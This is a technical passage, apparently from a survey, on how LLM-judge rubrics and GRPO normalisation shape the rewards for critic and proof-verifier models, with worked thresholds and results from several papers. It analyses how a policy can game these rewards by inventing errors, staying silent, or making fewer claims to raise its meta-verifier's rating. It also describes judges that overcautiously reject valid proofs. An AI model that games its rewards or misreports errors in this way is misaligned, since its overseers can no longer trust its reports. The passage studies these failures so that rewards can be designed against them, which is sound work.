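Within a group, c and q₀ are the same for every trace, so the reward ranks the traces by q alone. Checking whether the executor succeeds would give the same ranking without a judge.

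In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the reward model during training and was prompted with the same grading criteria. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged traces (95.5%).

| Reward for the planner (Qwen2.5-7B) | Average score on four coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5 |
| Executor's success only | 52.3 |
| Prompted judge with uplift | 51.5 |
| Trained reward model without uplift | 51.6 |
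| Trained reward model with uplift (TraceLift) | 54.9 |

The prompted judge did 0.8 points worse than no judge. The lemma predicts a tie, and a gap this small could easily be chance. The experiment does show that a developer should look at the distribution of scores before starting a training run.

It is weaker evidence against prompted judges in general, because the judge was a small model of the same size and family as the planner, and its prompt described only the two ends of the scale. The trained reward model could tell good reasoning from bad, at least on the artificial faults, but even it did no better than the saturated judge (fourth row of the table) until the researchers multiplied its rating by the uplift.

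### Scoring tokens instead of whole traces

A single score for the whole trace rewards or penalizes every part of it equally. If trace C in the pens example gets a zero, training makes both its false claim about step 2 and any accurate summary of the problem before that claim less probable. Step-level rewards are more precise, but they require a judge that can find the faulty step. Token-level rewards are even more precise, and *Grad2Reward* derives them from the judge's internal calculations.

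*Grad2Reward* measures how much each token in the policy's output influenced the judge's answer of True or False. Inside the judge, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding, eₜ. The method computes the gradient gₜ, which describes how the log-probability of the judge's answer would change if the embedding changed slightly, and multiplies the two to get an attribution score, bₜ = gₜ · eₜ. A softmax turns these scores into positive shares αₜ that add up to 1, and each token earns

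rₜ = αₜ × r,

where r is the reward for the whole output. The total stays the same, and only its distribution over the tokens changes.

A token's advantage depends on the sum of its own reward and the rewards of all later tokens, compared with the same sums across the group. If a reward of 1 is split among four tokens in shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their sums are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The last token's sum therefore tends to fall below the group's average, even in an excellent output.

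The method still works well. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading criteria, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 32.2 to 39.5 with ordinary GRPO and to 44.5 with *Grad2Reward*. *Grad2Reward* matched ordinary GRPO's results in a little over half as many training steps. The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and replacing it with a much larger model raised the score only to 45.9.

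A developer could apply the same calculation to the token that states a zero-to-ten judge's score, but *Grad2Reward* does not test this. The calculation requires access to the judge's weights, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. The attribution also identifies the words that influenced the judge's output, which may not be the words that were right or wrong.

### Using scores offline

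A developer can also collect the scores first and train later. The simplest method is threshold filtering, which keeps every trace above a fixed score for fine-tuning. Absolute scores matter in this method. A threshold of 8 would reject all eight traces in the earlier example, and a judge that scored every trace one point lower would shrink the training set but would not affect GRPO.

A preference pair records only which of two traces scored higher. The developer matches a high-scoring trace with a low-scoring one for the same prompt, say a 6 with a 2, and trains the policy to favour the first. Requiring a gap of several points keeps out pairs whose scores differ only by noise, but leaves less data for training.

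Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n traces for each prompt. Hyun and colleagues generated 12 traces for each of 10,000 device recipes, used various methods to select one trace per recipe, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the selected traces. The smaller model's error is the average distance between its predicted efficiencies and laboratory measurements, in percentage points.

| How they chose the traces | Error of the fine-tuned model | Physically impossible predictions |
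|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.96 | 35.2% |
| Highest judge's score | 1.89 | 35.4% |
| Physics-based rules | 1.81 | 27.7% |

The judge improved accuracy slightly but did not reduce impossible predictions, and it roughly doubled the number of tokens processed. The comparison was not quite fair, because the rules accepted a trace only if its prediction was within one percentage point of the measured efficiency, while the judge never saw the measurement. Like the judges in the vulnerability studies, it might have done better with a reference.

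Puzzlingly, the judge scored its own picks lower than the rules' picks. When Hyun and colleagues applied the same grading prompt to the selected traces, the judge's picks averaged 6.55 and the rules' picks averaged 7.51. The rules discarded about a fifth of the recipes because no trace passed, and these were probably the hard ones. But that would explain the whole gap only if the judge's picks for the discarded recipes averaged below 3.

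In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger selection test on mathematics. They chose one trace from 33 for each of 5,000 problems and fine-tuned five models on the chosen traces. Choosing by a judge's overall score beat random choice for all five models, and raised the average result of the largest, Qwen-3-14B, from 70.2 to 73.4.

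A measure tailored to the model being trained raised it to 78.6. This measure favours traces that the model is unlikely to write but whose words are still among its likelier options at each point, on the theory that such traces are new to the model but not too hard for it to learn from. A judge that scores only quality cannot identify those traces. Even a crude rule that rewarded length and words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" reached 72.3, only about a point below the judge.

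## How does the scoring prompt penalise hallucinated errors?

The penalty's effect depends on how low the prompt scores a hallucinated error, on the other scores it sets, and on how the training algorithm rescales them all. A policy can report an error or not, and either choice can be right or wrong, so the prompt has to set four scores that are consistent with each other. Rescaling can then weaken the penalty or turn it into a reward for not reporting errors.

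### Why a checker needs a penalty

McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. Training CriticGPT brought its rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks well below ChatGPT's, but the rate was still much higher than that of human reviewers.

CriticGPT's reward had no separate term for hallucinations. The contractors who ranked critiques for its reward model had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise ones. OpenAI adjusted the balance after training with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

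reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

This search keeps an extra claim if it lowers the reward model's score by less than λ. Raising λ therefore gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. Across four settings of λ, CriticGPT criticised between two and five passages on average. McAleese and colleagues could explore the full trade-off by varying λ, but didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

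Combining several checkers has a similar effect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so flagging every paragraph would not have lowered a system's score.

*FLAWS* (2025), another test of finding errors in papers, lets a model submit up to ten excerpts and counts a success if any of them overlaps the real error. The cap limits guessing, but up to nine of the ten excerpts can be wrong without a penalty, so a policy trained on this score would learn to submit all ten.

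*PaperCritic* (2026) trains a model to review papers. When the researchers replaced the precision term in the training reward, the model still found about as many real problems, but its reviews lost most of their precision.

### Published prompts that come close

The published prompts closest to this recipe each lack part of it. OpenAI's sample prompt, described earlier, gives zero for invented policy details, but it grades answers to questions rather than reports of errors. The ten-point prompt from Hyun and colleagues marks down errors in the trace's own reasoning, not false reports about someone else's work. *CriticEval* (2024) has GPT-4 score critiques from 1 to 10, with a human-written critique fixed at 8 for comparison, but this reference score doesn't specify how much to deduct for an invented error.

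*CoMAS* (2025) makes the judge consider whether reported mistakes are real. One model lists every mistake it finds in a solution, and the scoring prompt tells the judge to give 3 if none of them is real and 1 if any is fatal. However, the score rates the solution, not the model that listed the mistakes.

Three other prompts do grade the checker's output:

- *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses a scale from 1 to 7. A critique with the wrong verdict gets 1 to 3, and one with the right verdict gets 4 to 7.
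- *From SFT to RL* has three labels. An analysis that calls vulnerable code vulnerable but gives the wrong root cause is "partially incorrect", which earns the same reward as an incorrect one.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a critique with reference critiques and computes precision (the share of its points that match) and recall (the share of reference points it covers). The score is F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

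Applied to the faulty pens solution, they would rank the three traces differently.

| Prompt | A: finds the real error | B: reports no error | C: hallucinates an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Critique of Critique* | 6 or 7 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| *From SFT to RL* | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first scale, trace C scores well above trace B, because a 5 is for critiques that miss the important errors but still say the answer is wrong. A policy trained on this scale would earn more reward by inventing an error whenever it was confident that a solution was wrong but couldn't locate the actual error.

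F1 has a less obvious weakness. It can also be written as 2T / (N + M), where T is the number of matching points, N the number of points in the critique and M the number in the reference. Adding a point that has a chance p of matching raises the expected score if

2(T + p) / (N + M + 1) > 2T / (N + M),

which simplifies to p > F1 / 2. Since F1 is at most 1, it never pays to hold back a claim that is more likely to be true than false, and a poor critique can gain from claims that are probably false. F1 also can't reward a checker for passing clean work, because there are no real errors to match.

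### A rubric for the pens example

The wording and scores below are invented for illustration. The judge would receive the problem, the solution, the policy's trace and a reference giving the location of the error or indicating that there is none.

> Compare each error the trace reports with the solution and the reference. If any reported error does not exist, give 0, even if the trace also finds a real error or correctly calls the solution faulty. Do not penalise a correct remark that a later step inherits an earlier mistake.

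| What the trace does | Score |
|---|---|
| Reports the real error and nothing false | 9 |
| Reports no errors, and there are none | 9 |
| Reports no errors, but there is one | 4 |
| Reports any error that does not exist | 0 |

Trace A gets 9, trace B gets 4 and trace C gets 0. The words "even if" matter most for trace C, because its verdict on the solution is right. The last sentence of the prompt prevents a penalty for correctly saying that the final answer of 150 is wrong because of step 1.

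This rubric also gives 0 to a trace that finds the real error in step 1 but then makes a false complaint about step 2, so the policy gets no credit for finding the error. A designer could instead subtract three points for each false claim, which would lower this trace's score from 9 to 6. But three false claims would bring the score to zero, and any beyond that would add no further penalty.

### When reporting an error pays

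Suppose the policy suspects one particular error, which is real with probability p. If it is not real, the material is clean. Let H be the score for a true report, m for a missed error, c for rightly passing clean work and h for a hallucinated error. The expected score is

pH + (1 − p)h if the policy reports the error, and

pm + (1 − p)c if it stays silent.

Reporting has the higher expected score if p(H − m) > (1 − p)(c − h), or

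p / (1 − p) > (c − h) / (H − m).

The numerator is the reward lost for a false report on error-free work, and the denominator is the reward gained for a true report on faulty work. This matters even if the policy doesn't calculate p, because over many examples, training favours the kinds of report that are true more often than the threshold requires.

| H | m | c | h | Reporting pays if p is above |
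|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Lowering h from 3 to 0, the lowest score the scale allows, raises the threshold only from 0.55 to 0.64. Raising m by three points raises the threshold further, but it does so by making missed errors more acceptable.

A user who wants every report to be at least 90% likely to be true needs (c − h) / (H − m) to equal 9. On a zero-to-ten scale, c − h can't exceed 10, so H − m can be at most about 1.1. If finding the error scored 10, missing it would have to score at least about 8.9. The judge would then need to apply a one-point gap consistently across thousands of traces, and the policy would gain little from looking for errors.

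The limit no longer applies if the judge only identifies which of the four outcomes occurred and a program assigns the reward. With H = 9, m = 4 and c = 9 unchanged, a threshold of 0.9 requires h = −36.

The penalty also weakens if the judge overlooks some hallucinated errors. If it scores 70% of them 0 and the rest 9, their average score is 2.7, and the threshold falls from 0.64 back to about 0.56. The penalty therefore depends as much on how well the judge can check that a reported error exists as on the number in the prompt.

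### What group normalisation does to the penalty

The threshold applies if training uses the raw scores. GRPO standardises scores within each group, so penalising one trace changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose eight traces on a faulty solution consist of two true reports scored 9, four misses scored 4, and two hallucinated errors scored h.

| h | True report | Missed error | Hallucinated error |
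|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.71 | −0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0 | +1.49 | −0.08 | −1.33 |
| −36 | +0.76 | +0.48 | −1.72 |

Lowering h from 3 to 0 discourages hallucinated errors more, as intended. It also removes most of the pressure against misses, because the lower scores reduce the group's mean until a miss, which scores 4, is almost average. At h = −36, which gives the 0.9 threshold on paper, misses in this group score well above average, so training makes them more probable.

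The size of the penalty sometimes makes no difference. If seven traces score 6 and one scores lower, the low one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it scored 4 or 0, just as the lone high score described earlier gets 2.65 however high it is. In any group with only two different scores, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages.

On material without errors, the judge usually gives a group of traces only two different scores, because each trace either passes the work or hallucinates an error. If six traces pass it and two do not, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 for any hallucination score h below 9, so lowering h further does not change them. The penalty's size matters mainly on faulty material, where the judge can give three or more different scores.

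Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean. In the group of seven 6s, a score of 4 would get −1.75 and a score of 0 would get −5.25, so a larger penalty would have a stronger effect. This version is probably better for a designer who wants the numbers in the rubric to keep their relative sizes.

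### Clean examples

If all the training material is faulty, the threshold above no longer applies. A report that turns out to be false then competes with a miss, which scores m, and not with a correct pass, which scores c. Reporting pays if

p > (m − h) / (H − h).

With H = 9 and m = 4, this threshold is 0.17 for h = 3 and 0.44 for h = 0. The policy can learn that there is always an error and that a fairly weak suspicion is worth reporting. If h is higher than m, any guess scores higher than reporting no error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in WildBench, a test that scores chatbot answers out of ten. Its scoring guide ranks "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations, so a model that is unsure should guess.

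Clean examples restore the penalty for a false alarm. Under GRPO, the number of clean examples matters more than the number of points a false alarm loses, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group whose scores vary the same total weight (the squared advantages always add up to the number of traces). A designer who wants fewer false alarms can therefore add clean examples instead of lowering h.

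The clean and faulty examples should also look alike. McAleese and colleagues worried that planted bugs might be too easy to spot, so they asked contractors to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They also trained models to guess whether someone had tampered with the code, and small models struggled. If the planted errors had been obvious, a policy could have learned to detect tampering without learning to review code.

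Comparing matched versions of the same material helps identify hallucinated errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has each AI system review four versions of a paper: one clean copy to measure false positives, and three copies with up to four planted errors each. *VULPO* uses code from before and after a security repair, but its judge prompt for repaired code asks only about the original vulnerability, not whether every error the policy reports exists.

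McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", to see how often that reviewer had missed errors. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

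### When a checker learns to stay silent

If the penalty is too strong, the policy can learn to report no errors. CriticGPT showed some of this tendency. Without the search that lengthened its critiques, it had much higher precision than ChatGPT but lower recall. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, although McAleese and colleagues think this was partly because they trained it with less compute.

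Group normalisation can start pushing the policy towards reporting no errors, even with scores between zero and ten. Suppose that early in training half the traces hallucinate an error, so a group scores 9, 9, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 3.25, so each miss, which scores 4, gets an advantage of +0.20. Training then encourages the policy to miss errors.

A policy that rarely reports errors can also be hard to correct. If every trace on a faulty solution misses the error, they all score 4, which is the same saturation that Han, Shi and colleagues analysed. If a policy reports an error in only 5% of its traces, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no report (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66) and so provide no training signal.

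A model can under-report errors even without a penalty for hallucinated ones. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to judge each step of its own reasoning as it goes. After fine-tuning on examples, the model marked 11% of its steps as wrong, when the true figure was about 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers and correct formatting barely changed this. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of steps marked wrong to 23%, against a true rate of 19%. The model had clearly stopped passing nearly every step, but the similar totals don't show that it marked the right ones as wrong.

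Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that small changes to the reward could make a critic either too timid or too aggressive. Their critic comments on a solution to a maths problem, and a second model, the actor, revises the solution. One reward gave the critic 1 point if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 otherwise. If every report led to the matching change in the answer, the formula above would give a threshold of

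0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.17.

The critic duly became aggressive. It helped the actor fix more wrong answers, but did little to stop it from spoiling right ones.

Another reward gave 1 point whenever the revised answer was right, and a third gave the difference between the revised and original answers' correctness. Both correspond to a threshold of 0.5, and both made the critic overly conservative. The formula suggests this is because a correct report of an error earns nothing if the actor can't fix the error, so the critic needs to be more than 50% sure before reporting one.

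Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right, then adding the reward for successful revisions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best rival method, and the actor's accuracy was 48.6% instead of 46.1%. Both methods used a model with 3 billion parameters. Rewarding correct verdicts on both right and wrong answers discourages the critic from missing real errors and from reporting false ones. This reward would still give trace C full marks, so it can't replace having the judge read the explanation.

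### A fixed penalty in SCOP

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, use a rule instead of a judge to apply the penalty. In their system, SCOP, one model solves a maths problem, critiques its solution and then writes several corrections. The reward for the critique is

k/n + h(c),

where k is the number of right answers among the n corrections. The penalty h(c) is −1 if the rule detects what they call a hallucination, and 0 otherwise.

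The definition of a hallucination covers both reporting an error in a correct answer and finding no error in a wrong one. It doesn't cover trace C, which misidentifies the error in a faulty solution. In such cases, the reward depends only on whether the corrections succeed, and a correction might reach 160 by redoing the multiplication that trace C accepted.

SCOP subtracts the same amount for a false alarm and a miss, so it pushes the threshold for reporting an error towards 0.5 instead of favouring caution. Suppose that a true report leads to a right correction 40% of the time, a false alarm makes a right answer wrong 20% of the time, and reporting nothing leaves the answer unchanged. The threshold would be 0.33 without the penalty and 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.4) = 0.46 with it.

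Bao and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty. The numbers below are average accuracies when they gave an extra 1.0 for a correct final correction.

| Values of h(c): hallucination, no hallucination | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| 0, +1 | 67.9 | 77.5 |
| −1, +1 | 68.6 | 78.5 |

The penalty alone did worst, and combining it with a bonus did best. The paper concludes that moderately widening the range helps, but the evidence is weak. The first two versions differ only by one point added to every critique, and that should not change which critiques the algorithm prefers. Yet their results differ by 0.7 and 1.4 points, about as much as the gain from widening the range, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

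The full SCOP method beat the strongest rival by 5.4 points on the DeepSeek model and 3.7 on Qwen. Removing the critique reward lowered scores by about five points on each, but Bao and colleagues did not test removing just the penalty. On MATH problems, the Qwen version changed 11.7% of answers from wrong to right but, despite the penalty, also changed 6.4% from right to wrong, both higher rates than any rival's.

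### Four weighted outcomes in ReCrit

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate reward for each of four outcomes. Its policy answers a science question, receives a comment that may challenge or support the answer, and answers again. ReCrit scores changes of answer rather than reports of error, but its outcomes closely match the four in the rubric.

| First answer → second answer | Reward | Nearest outcome for a checker |
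|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 | True report (H) |
| Right → right | +0.6 | Rightly passing clean work (c) |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 | Missed error (m) |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 | Hallucinated error (h) |

With these weights, changing an answer increases the expected reward if the change is more than (0.6 + 1.0) / (1.0 + 0.1) = 1.45 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a correct one wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another carries no extra penalty.

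Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions that the policy corrected from 3.5% to 5.1%. Raising it to 0.4 made the policy change more right answers to wrong ones, as the formula predicts, because the required ratio falls to 1.14. It also made the policy correct fewer wrong answers, which the formula doesn't predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy overreacts to criticism when the penalty is too strong.

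The ReCrit paper adds the method's parts one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model and averages the results over three science tests.

| Version | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
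| More weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model to settle the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased helpful and harmful changes about equally. Separating the outcomes produced most of the improvement from the reward, and adjusting the weights then reduced the harmful changes by about a third. The last addition, which was not part of the reward, gave the best accuracy but nearly tripled the share of right answers that became wrong, to well above the untrained model's rate.

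## How can a reported error be checked before it is rewarded?

In ReCrit and SCOP, a program can check whether a change of answer was a mistake by comparing the new answer with the correct one. A written claim is harder to check. If a policy reports that the third step of a proof divides by zero, someone has to read that step and decide whether it does, and if that decision is wrong, the penalty will be too.

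### A right score with invented reasons

Shao and colleagues met this problem while training the proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier reads a proof, describes its faults and gives it a score s′. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the reward was

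R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematician's score and R_format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The faults that the verifier describes appear nowhere in this formula. On a fatally flawed proof, a verifier can make up a flaw, give a score of 0 and collect the full reward, much as trace C does when a rule checks only the verdict.

Their remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the errors in an analysis exist and justify its score. They first trained a verifier with the simple reward and had mathematicians rate its analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. They used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which critiques an analysis and predicts its rating. It earned more the closer its prediction came to the mathematician's. The meta-verifier's rating, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

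R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

They also trained the verifier on the rated analyses, so the finished model can do both jobs.

The meta-verifier only has to check that the proof contains what the analysis describes, and that each alleged defect is real and correctly explained. Its prompt doesn't require it to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is right. The analysis gets 0 if every alleged defect is false and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the defects. An analysis that reports no defects can also get 1, even if the proof is obviously wrong.

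These rules and the formula for R_score give the following rewards.

| True score | What the verifier does | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finds the fatal flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Finds it but adds a false claim, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Invents a flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Reports nothing, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reports nothing, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
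| 1 | Invents a minor flaw, gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the case Shao and colleagues wanted to fix, and the reward there drops from 1 to 0. The fourth row shows why R_meta can't be used alone. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes a failure called claim minimization, in which an agent raises its average score per claim by making fewer claims. A verifier trained only on R_meta could do the same by never reporting anything. R_score prevents this, but only partly for minor flaws, since a verifier that overlooks one still earns half the reward.

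With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, the same model that had supplied the reward. Some of the rise could come from the verifier writing analyses in a way that this model rates highly, or from leaving out doubtful secondary complaints. The unchanged accuracy of the scores makes it unlikely that the verifier simply stopped reporting errors. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change in reward would have been much better evidence, but the paper gives none.

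Multiplying the rewards also has a drawback. If the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof a 1, R_score is 0 and the quality of its analysis doesn't affect the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniVerifier-M1* that with this design, the signal for learning to explain errors weakens as the verdicts get less accurate. Their verifier checks images against written descriptions. They tried separating the two tasks, rewarding only the verdict on one set of examples and only the location of the error on a second set, in which every example was faulty. This raised overall accuracy on a benchmark from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another. These gains are small, and the second set can't teach a policy when to report no error.

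Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to train the proof generator, which must assess its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the reward for the assessment, which is again R_score × R_meta. A generator whose proof scores 0 receives 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. A generator that writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately receives 1.

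### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with subtler flaws, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Expert labelling became slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it.
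3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault stands in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
5. The developers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

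The procedure relies on repetition. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 catches it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. Repeating the analysis also produces more false alarms, so the second step is necessary. If a single check is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Both calculations assume that the model's mistakes are independent, but a model that misunderstands a theorem will probably misunderstand it on every attempt. If all n analyses miss a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training penalises the verifier if it finds the flaw.

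### One model with and without the experts' notes

DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks claims without a reference. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much a reference can help, because it used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both with and without one. Its VerifierBench section contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error, any minor errors before it and the reasons for their verdict.

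In its first role, as a meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b receives a proof, another model's report on the proof and the experts' notes. The prompt forbids it to grade the proof again. A reported error counts as real only if it is in a step that the experts marked, the report gives essentially the same reason as the experts, and the text of the proof supports it. Its ratings of the reports agreed with experts' ratings 96.7% of the time.

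In its second role, gpt-oss-120b is one of eleven models that must find the errors without the notes. It accepted 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 39% of the invalid ones. A second scoring method also penalizes poor reasons for rejecting a proof, which lowers the 39% to 32%. The harmonic mean of 95% and 32%, which Kong and colleagues call balanced F1, is 47.9.

| | With the experts' notes | Without them |
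|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Problem, proof, another model's report, notes | Problem and proof |
| What it has to do | Compare the report with the notes | Find the errors and explain them |
| Result | 96.7% agreement with experts | Balanced F1 of 47.9 |

The two results use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The tasks also differ. The first is mostly reading comprehension, because the model only has to decide whether two texts about the same proof contain the same criticism. The second requires enough mathematics to notice, for example, that a proof about curves never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The benchmark also favours difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a weaker verifier kept changing its verdict.

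Even so, the contrast suggests that a judge can reliably judge errors it could never have found, as long as someone else has found them first. *VULPO* reports a similar contrast for code. Given a description of the vulnerability and its repair, the same model correctly judged 399 of 400 analyses by a small model, Qwen3-4B. When it had to find vulnerabilities itself, it was right about both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the code only 22% of the time.

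The 399 correct verdicts are weaker evidence of the judge's skill than they seem. Qwen3-4B identifies the intended vulnerability only about 9% of the time in the study, so a judge that rejected every analysis would have been right about 365 times. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker judge, was wrong 59 times even with the same reference, usually because it accepted flawed reasoning about the right type of vulnerability.

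Neither study tested a judge that, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, has no notes but is given the exact claim to check. Checking one claim should be easier than searching a whole proof for errors. Confirming that 15 × 12 is not 170 requires no answer key, though confirming that a step does not follow from a theorem may require almost as much expertise as noticing the error.

The experts' notes can mislead the judge if the experts overlooked a real error. Kong and colleagues avoid part of this problem. Because the experts did not have to annotate steps after the first fatal error, an error reported in those steps is penalised only if the proof's text contradicts or fails to support the report.

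### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, using gpt-oss-120b to reward its reports by comparing them with the experts' notes. A report that matches the notes gets 1. One that finds the fatal error but misses some minor ones, or adds a few minor false claims, gets 0.75. A correct rejection with poor or wrong reasons gets 0.5, and a wrong verdict gets 0.

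This scale scores trace C from the pens example (0.5) above trace B (0). *The Critique of Critique* ranks them the same way, so this scale has the same weakness. DeepSeek's product gives trace C a 0.

The next table shows how often each version of the verifier was right about 94 held-out proofs. The third row replaces the verdict-only reward, and the fourth to sixth rows each add one change to the row above.

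| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
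| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding reasons raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points over rewarding verdicts alone. The difference on invalid proofs is 4.8 points, which is only two or three proofs if about half of the 94 are invalid. The table covers only verdicts, so it can't show whether the explanations improved, which was the purpose of the reward. Together with DeepSeek's result, these scores suggest that checking reasons doesn't make verdicts worse and may improve them slightly.

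The training data had a much larger effect. Most of the extra annotated proofs were invalid, and training on them made the verifier reject too many valid proofs. To balance them, Kong and colleagues had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repairs that strong models judged correct. Adding these raised the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted from 57% to 81%.

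The last change runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if every pass does. If the passes were independent, a verifier that accepts valid proofs 81.4% of the time would accept only 0.814⁸, or 19%, under this rule. It actually accepted 79.4%, so the eight passes must have given the same verdict on nearly every valid proof, including those they wrongly rejected. This agreement means that requiring unanimity rejects few additional valid proofs. It is also a concern for automatic labelling, because repeated analyses by one model may add much less information than the same number of independent analyses.

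The final verifier outperformed GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points, though the comparison may not be fair. Kong and colleagues' pipeline can also use a correct solution to each problem, which models tested on VerifierBench cannot.

### Complaints that are true but trivial

On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, about a fifth of all the valid ones. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated an omitted routine step, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. In one type of case, the proof used a standard approximation without deriving it, as most textbooks would.

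The steps these complaints identify really are missing, so the complaints are not hallucinated in the simplest sense, but the omissions don't make the proof wrong. A judge with the same standards as GPT-5.5 would confirm such a complaint and reward the policy for it, even if the prompt penalised "errors that do not exist". To discourage nitpicking, the prompt would have to define how serious an omission must be to count as an error.

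Experts also find this distinction hard to make. Kong and colleagues tell annotators that minor errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof, but the meta-verifier is prompted to count any proof with a minor error as incorrect.

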